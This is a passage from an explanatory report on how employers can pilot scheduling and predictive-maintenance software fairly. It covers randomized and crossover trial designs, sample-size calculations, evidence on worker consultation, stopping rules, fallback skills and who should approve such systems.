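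Workers on one site talk to each other and swap jobs, so those in one trial group can pick up the other group's methods. Lazovich et al. warn that this contamination can compromise any trial that splits workers within a worksite, and they recommend assigning whole groups instead. An employer with many sites could do that. NIH, the US medical research agency, recommends matching or stratifying the groups first, so the employer could, for example, pair similar depots and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the software.

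A predictive maintenance pilot should randomize machines rather than workers, and keep each machine on the same method for a long time. A bearing greased in March under the old method is still greased in April, so if the pilot switched methods every month, the new method's results would partly reflect maintenance done under the old one.

The measures should include results that the system doesn't optimize:

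| Result | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat faults | The same fault on the same machine within 90 days | The last results arrive three months after the last job |
| Rework | Hours spent correcting a finished job, charged to that job | Staff may book it as a new job |
| Near misses | Reports per 1,000 jobs | A fall may mean that people have stopped reporting them |
| Resignations | People who leave, plus a survey on who is thinking of leaving | With 30 workers and 15% leaving each year, expect only about two leavers in six months |

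Because so few people resign, surveying staff about their intention to leave matters more than counting resignations. *Effects of reducing the number of quick returns* describes a trial at a Norwegian university hospital. Researchers randomly assigned 66 units either to a schedule with fewer gaps of under 11 hours between shifts or to their usual schedule, and asked 1,314 staff at the start and after six months whether they intended to leave.

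A short pilot can miss a problem that grows over time. In the Peru experiment, Ferreira and Cermeño León found that the optimizer's disadvantage grew as the backlog built up. They also checked fines and appeals and found no sign that either method affected the quality of the legal work.

A careful pilot takes a lot of staff time. *Stable Schedules Study Report* (2018) describes a pilot on employees' schedules at the clothing retailer Gap. The company appointed a project manager and paid employees to attend focus groups. Researchers surveyed employees twice, spoke with store managers every two weeks for many months, and received company data every month for more than a year.

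Before the pilot starts, the employer should also ask managers and workers where they expect the system to do well, and seal the answers. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested removing checklists from a company's stores. All the benefit came from stores where regional managers had predicted the removal would work. The company then dropped a checklist that people found demeaning and kept another that helped coordinate production. A pilot of scheduling software might likewise support approval for routine jobs but not for fault-finding.

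### Why a 5-point change takes about 480 workers

The size of the pilot depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Suppose workers finish 40% of cases on time under the old method, and the employer wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for this. If every case were independent, the number needed in each group would be

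7.85 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² = about 1,531 cases

The 7.85 comes from the 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance level. But cases handled by the same worker aren't independent, because someone who finishes one case on time will probably finish others on time too. With 15 cases per worker and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number has to be multiplied by

1 + (15 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.4

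That makes about 3,673 cases, or 245 workers, in each group. The total is 490 workers for a rise from 40% to 45% and 470 for a fall from 40% to 35%, or about 480 either way.

Even with unlimited cases per worker, the pilot would need about 300 workers, because the differences between workers would remain. Randomizing whole sites would require far more workers. If cases from different workers at the same site have a correlation of just 0.02, the employer would need about 75 sites with 30 workers each.

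### What a site with 30 workers can do

A small site can have every worker use both methods, in random order. Each worker is then compared with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some are faster than others. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explains that medical researchers use this crossover design when they have too few groups for an ordinary trial, such as when a country has a limited number of intensive care units.

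| Design with 30 workers | Smallest change it has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|
| Half the workers use each method, 15 cases each | 20 points |
| Everyone uses both methods, 15 cases each in total | 12 points |
| Everyone uses both methods, 90 cases each in total | 5 points |

Each member of a repair crew might handle 90 jobs in a month or two. Peru's analysts each had about 15 cases over five months, so they would need two and a half years to reach 90.

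The crossover figures assume that differences between workers stay the same from one period to the next. If the correlation between a worker's cases falls from 0.10 within a period to 0.09 across periods, the site needs about 180 cases per worker instead of 90. If it falls to 0.08, no realistic number of cases is enough. Switching often, such as every week, makes a drop less likely. The formulas are also slightly optimistic for so few workers, and *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests simulating small trials or adding groups.

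If the site can't collect that many cases, it could pool its results with similar sites, or record how many days each case took, not just whether it met the deadline. It could also accept a pilot that would detect only a large loss, and rely on interviews, inspected parts and an easy return to the previous way of working to guard against smaller ones.

### Does involving workers make the system better?

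Experiments show that giving workers a say can raise productivity and reduce turnover. Wu and Paluck (2025) studied 65 groups with 1,752 workers in a Chinese factory in *Having a voice in your group*. Half the groups, chosen at random, held a 20-minute participatory meeting once a week for six weeks, and productivity rose. In *Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice*, Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham randomly chose workers in Indian garment factories to give anonymous feedback after a disappointing pay rise. Those workers were less likely to quit or be absent. According to VoxDev's *Improving management through worker feedback*, letting workers at a Chinese car maker evaluate their managers reduced turnover and raised productivity, mainly because the managers behaved better.

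These experiments matter for a pilot, although none of them involved designing software. If the employer consults only the workers who get the new system, their output may rise because someone listened to them. The employer should therefore hold the same meetings with the comparison group.

Giving workers a say in their shifts doesn't necessarily improve their wellbeing. Karhula et al. (2020) compared hospital employees who used participatory scheduling software with others on traditional schedules. The software users gained more control over their shifts, but their share of long shifts also rose more, and the software had little effect on their wellbeing.

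An industrial case shows more directly how workers can improve a design. Juurinen and Granroth (2026), in *From Factory Floor to ‘Collectively Intelligent’ Solutions*, describe a forest-products company that wanted a data platform for its production lines. Office staff and a few factory managers drew up ideas in workshops. The researchers then spent four weeks in the factories with 36 operators, interviewing each in a quiet room before watching them work. They found many of the ideas unworkable. The planners hadn't considered heat, noise, the layout of the lines or how wood can dry out, break, clog a line or cause a fire. The project team also couldn't say how operators wearing gloves would use the system.

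The company then held design workshops with operators. Software developers attended, so they heard the problems first-hand, and someone from the factory helped lead each session. Operators needed to air their frustrations before they would work on solutions. Some later built dashboards themselves. Juurinen and Granroth work for the consultancy that ran the project, and they give no figures on output or breakdowns. Their evidence that the original ideas wouldn't have worked is convincing, but it doesn't show how well the final system worked.

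The best figures from industry concern robots. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, compared German plants that first adopted robots between 2015 and 2018. Plants with a works council were about 12% more productive than those without one before the robots arrived and about 30% afterwards. They also trained more of their workers during the change. Findeisen and colleagues call this comparison descriptive, because plants with councils may differ in other ways. The estimate of the earlier gap is also so imprecise that the gap could have been as large as the later one. Plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots, which counts against the fear that councils block new technology.

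For AI, the evidence is mostly interviews. Partnership on AI's *Seeking Worker Input in the Use of AI* reports on two employers and three unions and concludes that both sides benefited from talking openly, but it measures no effects. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* calls the influence of workers' voice on AI adoption "largely unstudied". The institute's project on German works councils runs until September 2028.

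### How consultation becomes a formality

An employer can hold every required meeting and still leave nothing for workers to influence. The most common sign of this is that the employer signed the vendor contract before the first meeting. At that point, workers can probably discuss minor details such as screen colours, but not the system's objective function. The German trade union confederation DGB argued in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Good Work* (2020) that participation should begin when the employer defines the system's objectives.

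Representatives also need enough time and technical help to understand the system under discussion. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for employers, advises preparing the technical briefing before negotiations start. An employer that hands over 200 pages the night before the meeting has informed the representatives, but it hasn't consulted them because they have had no time to study the material.

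Another danger is that a pilot never ends. HIIG's *Negotiating artificial intelligence at the company level* reports that worker representatives have begun agreeing to "clearly defined and bounded" pilots as a negotiating strategy. Those bounds mean little if the software stays on after the pilot finishes. The agreement should say that the old method returns on a given date unless the approver signs off on keeping the software.

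An approver can check this fairly quickly by comparing the contract date with the date of the first meeting with workers, then asking what changed because of what workers said. If the workers raised 20 points and the employer changed nothing, the employer should be able to give a reason for each refusal.

### When to stop the system

The pilot plan should set the stopping rules before anyone has results to defend. If the system may have caused an injury or a dangerous failure, whoever is in charge of the shift should be able to suspend it at once, without asking head office.

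For harm that appears more slowly, the employer needs a numerical limit for stopping. Suppose 10% of repairs under the old method lead to a repeat fault within 90 days, so 200 jobs normally produce about 20. The employer could agree to stop using the system if a batch of 200 produces 30 or more. A harmless system would reach that limit less than 2% of the time. A system that doubled the repeat rate would reach it about 97% of the time, but one that raised the rate to 15% would reach it only about half the time.

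Lowering the limit to 26 would catch the rise to 15% about four times in five, but it would also stop a harmless system in one batch in ten. A railway might accept that, while an office might not. Checking more often also causes more false alarms. Even with the limit at 30, a harmless system has about a 10% chance of being stopped at least once in six batches.

The employer can stop using the software only if the old method still works. It should practise going back to that method before launch by switching the software off for a day. It should also keep the dispatcher's post until the pilot ends and make sure the contract lets it export its own work orders.

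### Checking whether people could still work without it

The ability to go back to working without the software will fade unless someone checks it. Reasonable times to check are just before launch, three months later, a year later and then every year, or every six months where a failure could endanger people. On a quiet day, the dispatcher makes the schedule by hand, and technicians diagnose a few faults on a training rig with the software's advice switched off. The employer then compares their times and mistakes with the results from before launch.

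Results should be reported separately for people hired since the launch, who may never have used the old method. If 15% of a crew leaves each year, only about half of the original members will remain after four years. A good average could then depend on a few veterans. If newer staff do badly, they need more practice without the software, and the employer shouldn't discipline them for it.

### Who should decide

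The argument for letting the employer set the conditions alone is that it pays for late jobs, lost customers and broken machines, and it can change a bad setting the same day. Shared decisions take longer to undo. The CHRO Association warns that a German works agreement binds the employer for a set term and takes months to end. But the employer's mistakes also harm other people, since workers suffer the injuries and passengers are at risk if a signal fails.

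Worker representatives can find out what the data leaves out, because workers tell them things they would hide from a manager. A right to refuse a system also gives the employer a reason to listen to them. In Germany, an employer that sets rules for using AI without the works council's agreement risks an injunction, according to Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026). Findeisen and colleagues found that councils made production workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs when robots were introduced, which is what those workers wanted. But representatives answer to the people who elected them, so they may not protect future recruits or customers as well.

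A regulator can speak for those outsiders. It can also require near-miss reports from every operator and spot patterns that no single railway has enough cases to see. But having a regulator approve every rota would be slow and expensive, and an inspector in the capital won't know which technician greases the pumps.

An outside auditor has the technical skill that many employers and unions lack, and may have seen the same product fail elsewhere. But the employer usually pays, so an auditor who finds too many problems may not get another contract. Letting the employer and the worker representatives choose the auditor jointly would help. The auditor also has to go out with a crew, because the documents will have the same gaps as the data.

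For a shop rota, the employer should decide whether to approve the system after talking to the staff. For railway signals, it makes more sense for the regulator to set the minimum evidence, an auditor to check it, and the employer and worker representatives both to sign. The worker representatives' signature gives a veto to people who know the work, while the regulator's minimum and the audit stop them and the employer from agreeing to a risk that falls on passengers.

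### Who has to prove that unrecorded skill matters

An employer can reasonably argue that anyone who claims a hidden skill should prove it, because no system would pass if a vague claim were enough to block it. Experts have often been confident and wrong, and nobody can refute a claim that can't be put into words. Some workers guard their knowledge because it gives them power, as the tobacco factory's maintenance crew did. Managers' discretion can also hide favouritism, as Ferreira and Cermeño León point out.

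Workers can reply that the employer wants the change, owns the records and decides who takes part in a trial, while a technician can't run a randomized trial on the pumps. Unrecorded skill isn't in the data, so workers who are required to prove it from that data are certain to fail.

In a small workplace, this argument can settle the decision. If the software cut on-time completion by 5 points, a pilot with 30 workers split into two groups and 15 cases each would detect the loss only about one time in ten, and would usually find "no significant difference". An employer who may deploy the software unless harm is proven would then go ahead, while one who must first prove that it does no harm could not, even if it were harmless.

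Under a fairer rule, the person claiming a skill would say which jobs it helps with and roughly how much, and the employer would then test the claim or keep the old method for those jobs.

If the test is inconclusive, the decision should depend on the worst plausible result. Suppose on-time completion fell by 2 percentage points in a pilot, with a margin of error from a 7-point loss to a 3-point gain. A parking permit office could accept the risk of a 7-point loss to save the dispatcher's time, then check again in six months. A railway that got the same figures for signal repairs should keep its dispatcher until it has more data.
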